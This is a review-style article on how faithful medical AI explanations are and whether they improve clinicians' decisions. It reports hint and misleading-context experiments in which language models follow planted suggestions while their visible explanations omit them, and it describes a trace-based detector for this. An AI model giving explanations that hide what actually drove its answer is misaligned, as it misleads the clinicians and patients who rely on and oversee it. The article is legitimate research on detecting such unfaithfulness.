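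A justification written after the answer cannot have caused it. It can only report what did, and the report is faithful only if the factors it names are the ones that would change the answer if they were different. Many explanations that clinicians see are probably of this type, because current reasoning models write a long reasoning trace, which commercial providers usually withhold, before they write the visible response.

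A citation implies that the passage both supports the answer and influenced it. Anyone with the record can check whether the passage supports the answer, but reading cannot establish whether it influenced the answer, so that needs a separate test.

### Removing one fact from a case

*Walk the Talk?* (Matton, Ness and colleagues, 2025) compared the facts that models mention with the facts that change their answers. It used 30 questions, each about an invented patient, from MedQA, a collection of US medical licensing exam questions.

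1. GPT-4o lists the facts in the case and writes a new version of the case without each fact.
2. The model under test answers every version 50 times and explains each answer.
3. The effect of a fact is the distance between the answers without it (*Q*) and with it (*P*): Σ_y Q(y) · ln[Q(y) / P(y)].
4. GPT-4o checks how often the explanations present the fact as an influence.
5. The faithfulness score is the correlation between effects and mentions. It is high if the explanations most often mention the facts that matter most.

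In one case, a 19-year-old woman collapses at cheerleading practice with low blood pressure and a slow pulse. In the emergency department she is alert and oriented. The staff note that she is anorexic, but she insists that she is overweight and refuses further fluids and meals. The question asks for the best long-term treatment, with cognitive-behavioural therapy and in-patient psychiatric care among the options. For Claude 3.5 Sonnet, a 2024 model from Anthropic, three of the facts gave these results:

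| Fact | Effect on the answer | Explanations that mention it |
|---|---|---|
| Mental status on arrival | 0.32 | 0% |
| Refusal of further treatment | 0.10 | 96% |
| Vital signs on arrival | 0.07 | 100% |

For example, suppose the model chooses one treatment 90% of the time and another 10%. An effect of 0.32 would mean that split changed to about 60% and 40%, and an effect of 0.07 to about 77% and 23%.

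A doctor reading these explanations would conclude that the patient's vital signs and refusal of treatment led to the recommendation. Both are sensible considerations, so the doctor would have no reason from the text to suspect that another fact mattered more. The recommendation may still be right, since mental status is also reasonable to consider.

Over all 30 questions, the faithfulness scores were 0.50 for GPT-3.5, 0.34 for GPT-4o and 0.30 for Claude 3.5 Sonnet. The 90% intervals are too wide to rank the models; GPT-4o's runs from 0.05 to 0.65. GPT-4o also made some errors when editing the cases. Like leave-one-out deletion, the method can underrate facts that overlap.

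The same approach works for attributes such as sex. In a non-medical example, Matton and colleagues asked GPT-3.5 to choose between a man and a woman for a nursing job. It chose the woman in 74% of trials, and still chose the woman in 70% after they swapped the candidates' genders. None of its explanations mentioned gender. A medical version would also need Yang and colleagues' control, a paraphrase of similar length.

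### Adding a hint

A hint test adds a suggested answer to the question. If the model switches to that answer, researchers check whether its explanation mentions the hint.

*Faithful or Just Plausible?* (Afolabi, Afolabi and colleagues, 2026) tested three commercial models from 2025 on 100 MedQA questions, with an added line stating that a particular option was correct. When the line was wrong, ChatGPT-5 chose the suggested option in 74% of cases, Claude 4.1 Opus in 80% and Gemini 2.5 Pro in 85%. Claude's explanations mentioned the hint about half the time, and those of the other two almost never did. Following the hint can be reasonable, since a user who supplies one may want the model to use it, but an explanation that leaves it out gives a false impression of independent medical reasoning.

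Hospital records contain misleading suggestions, for example when staff copy a mistaken diagnosis from note to note until it looks like established history. In *Untangling the Mechanisms of Misleading Context in Medical Question Answering*, Linzmayer and Elhadad (2026) compared two kinds of misleading sentence on 8,627 exam-style questions. One made a false clinical claim in favour of a wrong answer, and the other only asserted that the wrong answer was correct.

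The bare assertion was more effective than the false claim. GPT-5.4, a commercial model from March 2026, chose the wrong answer 49% of the time after a bare assertion and 21% of the time after a false claim. Assertions attributed to an authority raised GPT-5.4's choice of the suggested answer by 71 percentage points, compared with 4 points for those attributed to the patient.

For 1,153 of the questions, Linzmayer and Elhadad also checked whether the visible response mentioned the misleading sentence. The last column shows the share of all responses that chose the wrong answer without mentioning the sentence, calculated by multiplying their two percentages.

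| Model | Misleading sentence | Responses that do not mention it | Of these, chose the wrong answer | Share of all responses |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| R1-14B | Assertion | 73% | 88% | 64% |
| OSS-120B | Assertion | 93% | 72% | 67% |
| GPT-5.4 | Assertion | 87% | 61% | 53% |
| R1-14B | False claim | 10% | 9% | 1% |
| OSS-120B | False claim | 54% | 15% | 8% |
| GPT-5.4 | False claim | 52% | 2% | 1% |

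When a response does not mention a false claim, the model has usually not followed the claim either, so there was little to disclose. Responses that do not mention an assertion are much more worrying, because most of them are wrong.

Researchers can read the full reasoning traces of two open models, R1-14B and OSS-120B. These traces mentioned the misleading sentence in 81% to 98% of cases, far more often than the models' responses did. A second, weaker language model checked either the trace or the response for signs of outside influence. At a threshold that falsely flagged 5% of normal answers, it detected 78% of the misled answers from OSS-120B's traces, but at most 32% from any model's responses. These figures are probably optimistic because Linzmayer and Elhadad wrote the detector's instructions after studying the same data. Still, a hospital that receives only the response does not have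 the more informative text.

### What an omitted hint proves

Zaman and Srivastava (2025) argue in *Is Chain-of-Thought Really Not Explainability?* that an explanation that omits a hint may be incomplete rather than unfaithful. A short text must leave out most of what happens in a large network, but the steps it includes may still have influenced the answer.

One study tested three small models on non-medical questions. In at least 80% of the cases where a hint changed the answer, the written reasoning did not mention the hint. The study then applied other tests to this reasoning, such as replacing it with an ellipsis to see whether the answer changed. For some models, more than half of the reasoning that had not mentioned the hint passed another test.

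They also generated many explanations per question and calculated the chance that at least one mentioned the hint. With 16 explanations, that chance was about 90% for one model when the hint came from a supposed professor, but generating more explanations hardly raised it when the hint was hidden in formatting or metadata. A high chance across many explanations doesn't mean that any single explanation is likely to mention the hint. A model that mentions a hint in only 15% of its explanations has a 93% chance of mentioning it at least once in 16 independent explanations (1 − 0.85¹⁶).

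Linzmayer and Elhadad's data support part of the argument. They took 40 of R1-14B's reasoning traces that had reached the wrong answer without mentioning the misleading sentence. They cut each trace at several points, attached the first part to a copy of the question without the misleading sentence, and let the model finish. Any shift towards the wrong answer therefore had to come from the reasoning already written. The chance of the wrong answer reached 50% about a third of the way through a typical trace for false claims, and nearly three quarters of the way through for assertions. However, models may also settle on their answers late when there is no misleading sentence.

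Under the four conditions, this reasoning influenced the answer but was incomplete. Completeness matters to clinicians because the omitted factor may be the one that should have ruled out the answer.

### Editing the case and the reasoning

In *Right Diagnoses, Decorative Reasoning*, Xu, Gao and colleagues (2026) changed clinical details in four sets of medical questions and looked at the reasoning and the answer. When they replaced "acute" mountain sickness with "chronic" in one question, Llama-3.1-8B, a small open model, still reasoned about the acute form and recommended the same drug.

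They measured both outcomes for eleven open models, after edits that reversed a finding, changed its severity, or altered the patient's age or sex. The paper's figures imply the following split:

| | Answer stays the same | Answer changes |
|---|---|---|
| **Reasoning mentions the new detail** | 7.6% | 2.9% |
| **Reasoning does not mention it** | 72.9% | 16.6% |

Xu and colleagues' main evidence that the reasoning is disconnected from the case, the 72.9%, is weaker than it looks. Keeping the original answer was usually reasonable, since two clinicians reviewed 197 edited questions and found it still defensible in 98.5%. A concise explanation may also omit a patient's age if it makes no difference. The 16.6% is more troubling, because the edit changed the answer and the reasoning did not mention the new detail. Some of these changes may be due to wording, since harmless edits changed answers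 about as often as clinically important ones.

Xu and colleagues also altered the reasoning itself by cutting it short, deleting or reordering steps, or replacing a key word. The median change in accuracy for all 14 models was close to zero. In nine open models, asking for reasoning did not improve accuracy over asking for the answer alone. They call such reasoning "decorative", meaning that it does not drive the answer. They distinguish it from unfaithful reasoning, which must also misdescribe what did drive the answer.

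These results may not apply to harder problems. If a model can answer an exam question without writing out its reasoning, altering that reasoning will have little effect. Barez and colleagues describe the view that written reasoning becomes a necessary part of the computation when a task is too hard to solve without intermediate steps. The open models that Xu and colleagues tested were also small, with at most 14 billion parameters, and much weaker than the best models of late 2026.

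Afolabi and colleagues tested the evidence that models quote in their reasoning. Each model gave up to five reasons for its answer and copied a phrase from the question to support each one. Blanking out one of these phrases changed the answer only about 10% of the time. This does not show that the reasons were false, since a patient with four of five signs of pneumonia probably still has pneumonia.

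The paper also reports that removing phrases helped more often than it harmed, meaning that wrong answers became right at a higher rate than right answers became wrong. ChatGPT-5 had only 8 wrong answers and 92 right ones, so its first rate is based on very few questions. Overall accuracy still fell slightly for all three models.

### Citations to the record

ArchEHR-QA is a shared task, in which research teams test their systems on the same data. Each case contains a patient's question, a clinician's shorter version of it, a numbered list of sentences from a MIMIC note, and a clinician's answer. Annotators labelled each sentence from the note for relevance to the question. *A Dataset for Addressing Patient's Information Needs related to Clinical Course* (2025) introduced 134 such cases, tested three open models on them and found substantial room for improvement.

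*Overview of the ArchEHR-QA 2025 Shared Task on Grounded Question Answering* (Soni, Gayen and Demner-Fushman, 2025) reports that the task drew 29 teams and 75 systems. Some systems selected evidence first and then wrote the answer. *UTSA-NLP at ArchEHR-QA 2025* (Shields-Menard, Reimers and colleagues, 2025) describes this approach and reports that a model with 8 billion parameters identified relevant sentences better than one with 70 billion. *Loyola at ArchEHR-QA 2025* (Sethi, Miller and colleagues, 2025) describes using attention weights to link generated text to the note. Combining those weights with a method that groups similar sentences made the answers more factual than simple prompting did.

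The 2026 task had 167 cases and four parts, which *Neural at ArchEHR-QA 2026* (2026) describes:

1. Rewrite the patient's question in at most 15 words.
2. Find the smallest set of note sentences needed to answer it.
3. Write an answer of at most 75 words using only the note.
4. Match each sentence of the clinician's answer to the note sentences that support it.

*Yale-DM-Lab at ArchEHR-QA 2026* (2026) explains that F1 scores measure performance on the second and fourth parts. Suppose the annotators chose sentences 2, 5 and 9, and a system chose 2, 5, 6 and 7. Its precision is 2/4, its recall is 2/3, and its F1 score is 0.57. As in medical coding, the system loses points even if sentence 7 states the same finding as sentence 9.

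In the fourth part, the model cites sources for an answer that a clinician wrote, so its citations can be entirely correct but cannot describe how the answer came about. Similarly, when a model cites a correct source for its own answer, it may have used something else to produce that answer.

Suppose a patient asks why the hospital gave her furosemide. The model correctly answers that the drug removed excess fluid caused by heart failure, and cites a sentence in the note that says so. If someone deletes that sentence and the answer stays the same, the model may have relied on general knowledge about furosemide, or on another mention in the note. The ArchEHR-QA scores do not measure whether the answer depends on the cited sentence.

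Even supporting every claim with a source can be hard for a model. In *Verifiable by Construction*, Zhang, Chen and colleagues (2026) asked 14 models 222 questions about heart disease and diabetes, and told them to support every claim with an exact quotation. The sources were four US clinical guidelines, not patient records. Software checked whether each quotation appeared in the source, and a language model judged whether it supported the claim.

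| Model | Claims with an exact quotation | At least partly supported | Fully supported |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5-mini | 99.1% | 98.9% | 78.3% |
| GPT-5.4 | 98.3% | 98.3% | 75.6% |
| Claude Opus 5 | 98.0% | 97.7% | 37.1% |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 56.5% | 47.0% | 24.9% |

Claude Opus 5's quotations usually supported part of a claim but omitted a detail, which might be a dose or an age limit, so its low score does not mean that most of its claims were false. When the researchers searched the same guideline sections for better quotations, the share of fully supported claims rose to 85.1%. A busy clinician who sees a genuine quotation may still assume that it supports the whole claim.

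Checking sources is most useful when a model has invented something. In an example from *From Attribution to Abstention* (2026), a model summarised a consultation about weight gain, infertility and a skin condition, and added an explanation involving polycystic ovary syndrome, which nobody had mentioned. The explanation is medically plausible, and a clinician might have ordered hormone tests because of it. Requiring a source for each sentence would have exposed the addition.

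### The value of a readable reason

Unlike highlighted words, written reasons can express negation, connect several findings and explain why one diagnosis is more likely than another. A doctor can compare them with the patient's record and with medical knowledge. Barez and colleagues give the example of a model that reaches the right diagnosis by copying from similar training cases but explains it with textbook medicine. The explanation is unfaithful, but it can still help the doctor verify the diagnosis.

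Readers may mistake a model's written reasoning for a record of what the model did. Barez and colleagues examined 1,000 papers on chain of thought, the most recent from June 2025. Of the 35 about medical AI, 14 (40%) relied on the written reasoning as an account of the model's computation, compared with 21.7% of all the papers. The medical sample is small, but the methods or safety arguments in those 14 papers would fail if the reasoning were unfaithful.

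Asking clinicians to rate explanations does not solve this problem. Afolabi and colleagues had five physicians and ten lay people rate the three models' answers to 30 medical questions from an online forum. The physicians found clear differences in accuracy, completeness and potential harm, while the lay people gave all three models similar ratings. The paper calls the physicians' ratings measures of faithfulness, but the physicians saw only short answers to patients, so their ratings concern medical quality. The lay ratings suggest that people who cannot check the content of fluent answers can trust them about equally, even when the answers differ in quality.

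A doctor checking a model's explanation can also miss the real cause of its answer. Suppose an old note wrongly lists a pulmonary embolism, and the model repeats that diagnosis for a patient who is breathless with a fast pulse. Its explanation mentions the breathlessness and the pulse but not the old note. Both findings are in the record and consistent with an embolism, so the doctor finds nothing wrong. A longer explanation might also leave out the note. Deleting the diagnosis from the note and running the model again would show whether the answer depended on it.

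## Do explanations improve clinicians' decisions?

A doctor who finds nothing wrong with a model's explanation will probably trust the answer more, which helps the patient only if the answer is right. Studies of clinicians often don't distinguish between four outcomes: liking an explanation, understanding it, following the model's advice and deciding correctly. Suppose a readmission model highlights "infarct" in a discharge summary. The doctor may like the display, understand the colours and postpone the discharge because the predicted risk is high, but the extra night in hospital may still be unnecessary.

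### How more agreement can hide more errors

Suppose a model answers a yes-or-no question about each of 100 patients and gets 80 right. One group of clinicians sees only the answers, and a similar group also sees explanations.

| | Answers only | Answers with explanations |
|---|---|---|
| Follow the model when it is right (80 patients) | 68 | 76 |
| Follow the model when it is wrong (20 patients) | 8 | 16 |
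| Total agreement with the model | 76 | 92 |
| Correct decisions when the model is wrong | 12 of 20 | 4 of 20 |
| Correct decisions overall | 80 | 80 |

The explanations raise clinicians' agreement with the model by 16 percentage points, which would look like a success in a study that measured only agreement. But the clinicians' overall accuracy stays at 80%, and their accuracy on the 20 patients the model gets wrong falls from 60% to 20%.

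In general,

accuracy = p · a + (1 − p) · (1 − b)

where *p* is the share of cases in which the model is right, *a* is how often clinicians follow it in those cases, and *b* is how often they follow it when it is wrong. Here the explanations raise *a* from 0.85 to 0.95 and *b* from 0.40 to 0.80. If the model were right 90% of the time, the same behaviour would raise overall accuracy from 82.5% to 87.5%. If it were right 70% of the time, accuracy would fall from 77.5% to 72.5%. Researchers can therefore make an explanation look helpful or harmful by choosing how many wrong answers to include.

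*Explainable AI decision support improves accuracy during telehealth strep throat screening* used only cases where the AI's advice was correct, so anything that made people agree with the advice more often also made them more accurate. The paper acknowledges that agreeing with incorrect advice has different consequences.

### Experiments that measured diagnoses

One randomised experiment, run in 2022 and 2023, did include wrong advice. In it, 457 doctors, nurse practitioners and physician assistants from 13 US states read descriptions of patients with acute respiratory failure, looked at chest X-rays, and judged how likely pneumonia, heart failure and chronic obstructive pulmonary disease were. For some patients they saw predictions from a standard AI model, and for others from one that the researchers had deliberately biased. About half of the participants also saw image-based explanations.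 Without AI, the participants' accuracy was 73.0%.

| Change in accuracy, in percentage points | Prediction only | Prediction with explanation |
|---|---|---|
| Standard model | +2.9 | +4.4 |
| Biased model | −11.3 | −9.1 |

The explanations recovered about 2.3 of the 11.3 points lost to the biased model, with a 95% interval from −2.7 to 7.2. They did not protect clinicians from the model's bias, but they also did not clearly make them more likely to accept its errors. The harm in the table of 100 patients is therefore possible but not inevitable.

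*Which explainable AI methods in medical imaging are clinically impactful?* (Ud Din, Kemna and colleagues, 2026) reviewed 51 studies in which clinicians evaluated explanations of image models. In one of the more rigorous studies, 35 neurosurgeons read 25 brain scans alone, then with an AI prediction, and then with an added heatmap that coloured the areas that influenced the prediction. Their accuracy rose from 82.5% alone to 87.7% with the prediction and 88.5% with the heatmap. The heatmap's 0.8-point gain, or about seven of 875 readings, was not statistically significant and could have come from looking at the scan a third time. Of the decisions that surgeons changed because of the explanations, 31% were incorrect.

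*Dermatologist-like explainable AI enhances melanoma diagnosis accuracy* reports a more favourable result. The balanced accuracy (the average of sensitivity and specificity) of 76 dermatologists was 79.9% with AI predictions alone and 82.7% with explanations as well, a significant difference. The average gain does not mean that every dermatologist benefited. Accuracy rose for 34 of them, fell for 20 and stayed the same for 22, though some of these individual changes are probably due to chance.

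More detailed explanations can also make decisions worse. In a breast cancer experiment that Ud Din and colleagues describe, 28 clinicians were less accurate with detailed explanations than with the simplest AI display. Results from routine care conflict. In one emergency department, heatmaps shown to 45 physicians as they interpreted chest X-rays did not change their diagnoses. Another study, across three centres, reported a significant improvement in diagnosis.

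The review also counted how often studies found a positive effect. The table includes only studies that measured the outcome explicitly.

| Outcome | Studies | Positive effect |
|---|---|---|
| Clinicians understood the explanation | 33 | 25 (76%) |
| Clinicians trusted the model more | 33 | 24 (73%) |
| Clinicians found the explanation useful | 22 | 20 (91%) |
| Clinicians made better decisions | 34 | 23 (68%) |
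| Clinicians were less likely to accept wrong advice | 6 | 2 (33%) |

The 68% figure for decisions overstates what explanations achieve. It includes the neurosurgeons' rise from 82.5% to 88.5% as a positive result, although nearly all of that rise came from the prediction. Other studies in the group may have the same problem if they compared explained AI with no AI. Many were also very small, with 33 of the 51 studies involving ten clinicians or fewer.

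### Accepting wrong advice

The last row of the table is based on only six studies, and one of them shows how hard such results are to interpret. In *Which explanations do clinicians prefer?*, Bergomi, Nicora and colleagues (2025) showed ten clinicians in Italy a model's predictions about whether patients with COVID-19 needed to be in hospital. Each clinician judged ten patients, and the model was right about five of them. Every prediction came with three explanations based on tables of patient data: a SHAP chart, a small decision tree, and a Bayesian network, which is an inherently interpretable model.

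The clinicians agreed with the predictions 86% of the time, counting right and wrong predictions together. Ud Din and colleagues mistakenly describe this figure in one passage as the rate for deliberately misclassified cases. Half of the predictions were wrong, so in every 100 judgements, at most 50 of the 86 agreements can have been with correct predictions. The clinicians therefore accepted at least 36 of the 50 wrong predictions, or 72%.

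Bergomi and colleagues suggest that explanations may promote such over-reliance, but their experiment cannot show this because it had no group without explanations. The clinicians also saw the five correct predictions first, which may have built their trust before they saw the wrong ones. Interviews suggested that the wrongly predicted patients were harder to judge, and the "correct" answer was the decision doctors had made during the pandemic. Some agreement with the wrong predictions may therefore have been reasonable.

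An experiment with 92 radiologists and 2,760 decisions provides better evidence. Neither heatmaps alone nor heatmaps with numerical scores reduced the radiologists' reliance on incorrect suggestions. This contradicts the common assumption that explanations prevent over-reliance, though it does not show that they increase it. Ud Din and colleagues discuss the experiment but exclude it from their main analysis because its explanations were made by hand.

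*Eye tracking insights into physician behaviour* (2024) offers a possible reason. In simulated cases, physicians looked longer at unsafe AI recommendations than at safe ones, so they seem to have noticed that something was wrong. But they did not look appreciably longer at any of the four types of explanation, and they did not give more attention to the explanations they rated as useful. If doctors do not consult explanations when they have doubts, the quality of those explanations can hardly affect their decisions.

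Some designs try to make clinicians compare alternatives, which is sensible because a reader who sees only supporting evidence has little reason to reconsider. Ud Din and colleagues report that ten clinicians became more accurate when they saw arguments both for and against a diagnosis. In another experiment, with 16 clinicians, showing similar past cases raised accuracy from 78.8% to 80.9%. But both experiments were small, and the largest study in favour of example-based explanations had 118 participants who were not medical experts.

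It is still unclear whether explanations from newer systems improve clinicians' decisions. DHInsights' *When AI explains itself, does it help or hurt clinical decision-making?* (2026) reports on an August 2026 study in which primary care physicians and lay people judged images of skin. Explanations could do more harm than good in some situations, apparently because they were too persuasive.

### Explanations in words

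A language model can explain its answers in sentences, which may be easier to check than a heatmap. *The effect of medical explanations from large language models on diagnostic accuracy* (Spitzer, Hendriks and colleagues, 2026) tested such explanations with 101 US radiologists. Each diagnosed 20 patients from a short description and one or two scans. A control group of 24 worked without AI, and each of the others received one of three kinds of output from GPT-4, an OpenAI model from 2023.

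| Output | Radiologists | GPT-4's own accuracy | Gain over the control group | Followed GPT-4 when its diagnosis and explanation were wrong |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One diagnosis, little or no explanation | 24 | 75% | 5.0 points | 31% |
| Five possible diagnoses with short reasons | 30 | 65% for the first diagnosis | 2.5 points | 80% |
| One diagnosis with step-by-step reasoning | 23 | 80% | 12.2 points | 30% |

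Only the gain from step-by-step reasoning was significant. It was 7.2 points larger than the gain from a diagnosis alone (95% interval 0.3 to 14.2). Spitzer and colleagues conclude that the reasoning helps doctors notice and correct GPT-4's errors.

The last column does not support that explanation. Radiologists who saw the reasoning followed wrong advice 30% of the time, compared with 31% for those who saw almost no reasoning. They accepted GPT-4's correct diagnoses 94% of the time when its reasoning was wrong and 91% of the time when its reasoning was right. They seem to have judged the diagnosis more than the reasoning behind it.

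Part of the advantage may come from more accurate advice. The step-by-step output was correct for 16 of the 20 patients, and the plain diagnosis for 15. That one-patient difference could account for up to 5 of the 7.2 points. When Spitzer and colleagues kept only the cases in which all three outputs were equally right or wrong, the step-by-step format had no significant effect. They point out that this restriction removes the cases where AI support mattered most, and the advantage remained in a regression that adjusted for whether the output was correct. The result is encouraging, but the experiment does not cleanly separate the effect of the explanation from the effect of more accurate advice.

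Radiologists shown a list of five diagnoses followed the top suggestion in 80% of the cases where both it and its explanation were wrong. Spitzer and colleagues suggest that a list of five makes the possibilities seem complete, so doctors stop looking for others. Designers therefore can't rely on such a list to encourage doubt, even though it resembles ordinary medical reasoning, in which doctors consider several possibilities.

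*Comparison of SHAP and clinician friendly explanations* (2025) found that clinicians accepted advice more readily with a clinical explanation than with a SHAP chart or the result alone. The clinical explanation was added to the SHAP chart, so the group that received it also had more information. Acceptance measures how far clinicians move towards the model's answer. A doctor who plans to order two units of blood, but orders three after the model recommends four, has moved halfway even if the patient didn't need the third unit.

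### What clinicians say they want

Clinicians' stated preferences depend on the data and on how the explanation looks. Brown, Oguss and colleagues (*How Best to Explain Machine Learning Models to Clinicians*, 2026) asked 39 nurses and physicians about a model that predicts death or transfer to intensive care from vital signs and laboratory results. Participants compared three kinds of explanation: scores for each measurement, a counterfactual set of measurements that would lower the predicted risk, and a rule listing conditions sufficient for the prediction. They agreed more strongly that scores increased their trust (0.54 on a scale from −2 to +2) than that counterfactuals (0.37) or rules (0.30) did. About three quarters wanted only the few most important scores, and 46% wanted more than one kind of explanation shown together.

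The scores had an advantage in this comparison because their display also included every measurement shown in the other two explanations. The study also can't show whether the added trust was deserved. All five patients were invented cases that an expert had checked looked high-risk, and the model classified all five as high-risk, so participants never had to reject a prediction. Participants changed their own ranking of the important measurements more after seeing the scores than after seeing the other explanations, but the study didn't measure whether the new ranking was better.

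In *Prescribing a dose of transparency*, Haas, Högemann and Thomas (2026) interviewed 15 cardiovascular professionals in Germany about a prototype that warns of worsening heart failure. Most preferred a SHAP chart because it was easy to read. They considered simple rules too superficial. They valued counterfactuals because these seemed to suggest what to do, but that is also the main danger of counterfactuals, since a lower laboratory value may lower the model's predicted risk even though treatment to lower it might not help the patient.

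Bergomi and colleagues also found that clinicians preferred SHAP, which received 72% of the infectious disease specialists' choices but only 44% of the emergency doctors'. Two clinicians who thought aloud while they worked spent an average of 17 seconds on each SHAP chart and more than 30 on each decision tree. Each agreed with 90% of the predictions, so each must have accepted at least four of the five wrong ones, even with the explanations.

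People can also misjudge their own understanding. In a test cited by Ud Din and colleagues, 27 ophthalmologists often overestimated how well they understood AI outputs. Gambetti and colleagues found that explanations generally increased trust and diagnostic confidence, but often increased mental effort too. Preferences are useful for choosing a display that clinicians will agree to use, but they are poor evidence that the display improves care. None of these three preference studies compared decisions with and without explanations.

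### Explanations of hospital notes

Most research on explanations for models that read clinical notes has measured only which explanations people prefer. Donoso-Guzmán and colleagues found that few user studies of explanations use text at all. In medical coding, ratings of highlighted evidence show whether a passage supports a code, but not whether the highlights help coders find more of the correct codes or finish sooner.

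Hou and Wang (2025), in *Explainable AI for Clinical Outcome Prediction*, did use hospital notes. They trained a transformer to predict death in hospital from MIMIC-III admission notes and recruited 32 people with clinical experience, mostly nurses and only three of them doctors. Each participant saw four kinds of explanation:

- LIME scores, shown as words in two colours
- the 30% of words with the highest attention weights
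- the three most similar past patients
- reasons for and against the prediction, written by GPT-4

Fifteen participants ranked written reasons first and 12 ranked LIME first. None ranked attention first, and 21 complained that its highlights had little to do with the outcome. Highlighted words such as "of" and "with" particularly annoyed them.

These preferences have little to do with faithfulness, and a hospital that chose the most popular explanation would install the one with the weakest connection to its model. GPT-4 received the note and the transformer's predicted outcome and wrote plausible arguments about them, so its text could not show what the transformer had used. Attention, the least popular explanation, was the only one taken directly from inside the transformer, though that does not make it faithful either.

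The similar-patient explanations have a less obvious flaw, which is that the program searched only among past patients whose outcome matched the prediction. If the model wrongly predicted death, the clinician would see three similar patients who had died, even if many more similar patients had survived. Participants said this kind of explanation helped build trust, and several valued it as evidence. Showing the most similar patients regardless of outcome would give clinicians a fairer basis for that trust.

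The survey also could not show whether clinicians would notice a bad explanation, because Hou and Wang removed examples with obviously wrong or irrelevant content. The model was not strong. It classified 87.9% of the test patients correctly. Predicting survival for everyone would have been correct for 89.6%, but would not have identified any patients at risk. Most participants who preferred written reasons or LIME expected them to save considerable or significant time, but Hou and Wang did not time them.

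*Investigating the role of AI explanations in lay individuals' comprehension* is closer to a test of highlighting, since it gave people who were annotating records the highest-scoring words and phrases from a classifier of radiology report sentences. But the participants were lay people, and a clinician who already knows what "infiltrate" means may need quite different help. According to the paper, its simple, controlled explanations also may not have the same effects as those from systems such as ChatGPT.

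### What may carry over from images and tables

Studies that measure only trust or acceptance have the same weakness whether they use notes or scans, because agreement relates to accuracy in the same way for any kind of data. The specific results from scans are harder to apply to notes.

A heatmap on an X-ray marks an area without naming what is wrong there, whereas a highlighted line such as "new infiltrate in the left lung" states a finding that the reader can check immediately. Highlights may therefore help more in medical coding than the disappointing heatmap experiments suggest, because a passage can settle whether a code is justified. No passage can settle whether a patient will be readmitted, so a highlighted word helps the doctor little more than a heatmap does.

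Highlights also affect what people read. A radiologist can take in a whole chest X-ray, but few clinicians read an entire record, and highlights will direct many of them to a few lines. This could save a coder several minutes per case, but it could also lead the coder to miss a later note that rules out the highlighted diagnosis. Experiments with single images cannot measure either effect.

The evidence that doctors like SHAP charts comes from tables with few variables. The heart failure prototype used seven, each with a fixed meaning, whereas the meaning of a word in a note depends on the words around it. Some of Hou and Wang's participants found repeated highlights of the same word unhelpful. So a preference for a short bar chart is weak evidence that doctors would benefit from hundreds of coloured words.

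The experiment by Spitzer and colleagues comes closest to testing the explanations that language models write about records, but its case descriptions averaged only 55 words. A radiologist could check every step of the reasoning against the whole description in less than a minute. A discharge summary is usually far longer, and a doctor would have to read all of it to find a fact that the explanation left out. Doctors working from discharge summaries would probably reject wrong advice less often than the radiologists did.

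## How should an explanation be validated before clinical use?

Clinicians often cannot tell from an explanation that a model is wrong, so a hospital needs another safeguard. It could test the explanations before anyone relies on them, leave them out and test only the model, or choose a model simple enough to need no separate explanation. Researchers have defended all three options.

### Testing only the model

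In *The False Hope of Current Approaches to Explainable Artificial Intelligence in Health Care* (2021), Ghassemi, Oakden-Rayner and Beam argued that current explanation methods cannot justify decisions about individual patients. A doctor who sees "infiltrate" highlighted has no reliable way to check whether the model used the word as a doctor would, and so falls back on intuition. Even when an explanation correctly shows how the model reached its output, the output may be wrong. They argued that hospitals should rely instead on thorough tests of the model in many different populations. They saw more use for explanations that cover many patients, which can help developers find patterns of error.

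In *Why we do need explainable AI for healthcare*, Cinà, Röber and colleagues (2025) reply that the difficulty with explaining predictions for single patients mostly concerns images. A pixel means nothing by itself, so nobody knows whether the model recognised a kidney or something else in the highlighted area. A blood glucose value has a clear meaning, so a doctor can judge whether it is a sensible reason for the prediction. Words in notes fall in between. A doctor knows what "fever" means, but a highlight on "fever" in "no fever" does not show whether the model took the negation into account.

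They also argue for both testing and explaining models. Trials are slow and expensive, and an explanation may expose an implausible model before a trial begins. For example, it may show that a readmission model relies on one ward's template. Tests in other hospitals would show that the model is less accurate there, but not why.

Ghassemi and colleagues are right that an explanation cannot replace evidence that the model works. But if a hospital also displays explanations, testing the model alone is not enough, because the explanations can change which outputs clinicians accept. A hospital persuaded by Ghassemi and colleagues should either switch off local explanations or test them together with the model. It can still give global explanations to its developers. The argument is weaker for medical coding, where the highlighted passage may itself justify the code.

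### Choosing an inherently interpretable model

In *Stop Explaining Black Box Machine Learning Models for High Stakes Decisions*, Rudin (2018) argued that developers should build inherently interpretable models instead of explaining black boxes. She reasoned partly that a post hoc explanation must be wrong somewhere, because one that matched the model perfectly would be equivalent to it, and nobody would need the original. An explanation that agrees with the model 90% of the time is wrong the other 10%, and the user does not know when.

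This argument is convincing for a global surrogate, which is meant to stand in for the whole model, but less so for a local explanation, which can be true without being complete. The statement "Deleting 'infiltrate' lowers the output from 0.40 to 0.10" is exactly true of the toy pneumonia note, although it leaves out how the model treats fever. Readers may mistake such a statement for a full account. Rudin's proposal to call many such results "trends" or "summaries of predictions" would help.

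Rudin's other premise is that interpretable models are often just as accurate. The evidence comes mainly from structured data with meaningful features. In a project to predict failures in New York City's electrical grid, the performance of different algorithms varied by at most 1% on a fixed dataset. Interpreting the results helped the team correct the data, which improved the predictions significantly. The premise is harder to support for hospital notes, where NYUTron clearly outperformed a model built on word frequencies. Rudin's argument is a good reason to try an interpretable model first, but it does not show that a hospital can always use one without losing accuracy.

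If the parts of a readable model mean what their names suggest, its local and global explanations are faithful by design and need no deletion test. They still need to be tested with clinicians, who may misread a correct weight or act on it unwisely.

### Keeping post hoc explanations

*In Defense of Post Hoc Explanations in Medical AI* (Hatherley, Munch and Bjerring, 2026) argues that post hoc explanations can be useful even though they only approximate the model. Scientists learn from idealised models that are literally false, and doctors rely on colleagues whose stated reasons may not describe how they reached a judgement. A local explanation may likewise help a doctor predict how the output would change with different input, or recognise a wrong prediction. Global explanations may help show how a feature affects predictions across a whole dataset.

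The comparison with colleagues has limits, since a doctor can question a colleague and often knows how reliable that person is. Hatherley and colleagues claim only that explanations can help under some conditions, and experiments with clinicians have had mixed results. A hospital therefore has to test whether a particular display helps. Hatherley and colleagues cite a finding that placebic explanations, which give no insight into a recommendation, can produce about as much self-reported trust as genuine ones. This makes such tests harder to design, because a study that measures only trust could lead a hospital to approve a display that contains no information.

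A sound validation has six steps, with the cheaper tests before the expensive ones.

### Step 1: state the use and the user

The statement of intended use should be specific enough to test, such as "The highlighted passage helps a trained coder accept or reject each suggested code faster, without more errors", rather than "The highlights are accurate". It should name the users, the patients, the types of note, the time available and any uses the hospital does not intend. The intended use also determines which result matters most.

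| Intended use | Most important test |
|---|---|
| A coder checks suggested codes | Speed and accuracy with and without highlights |
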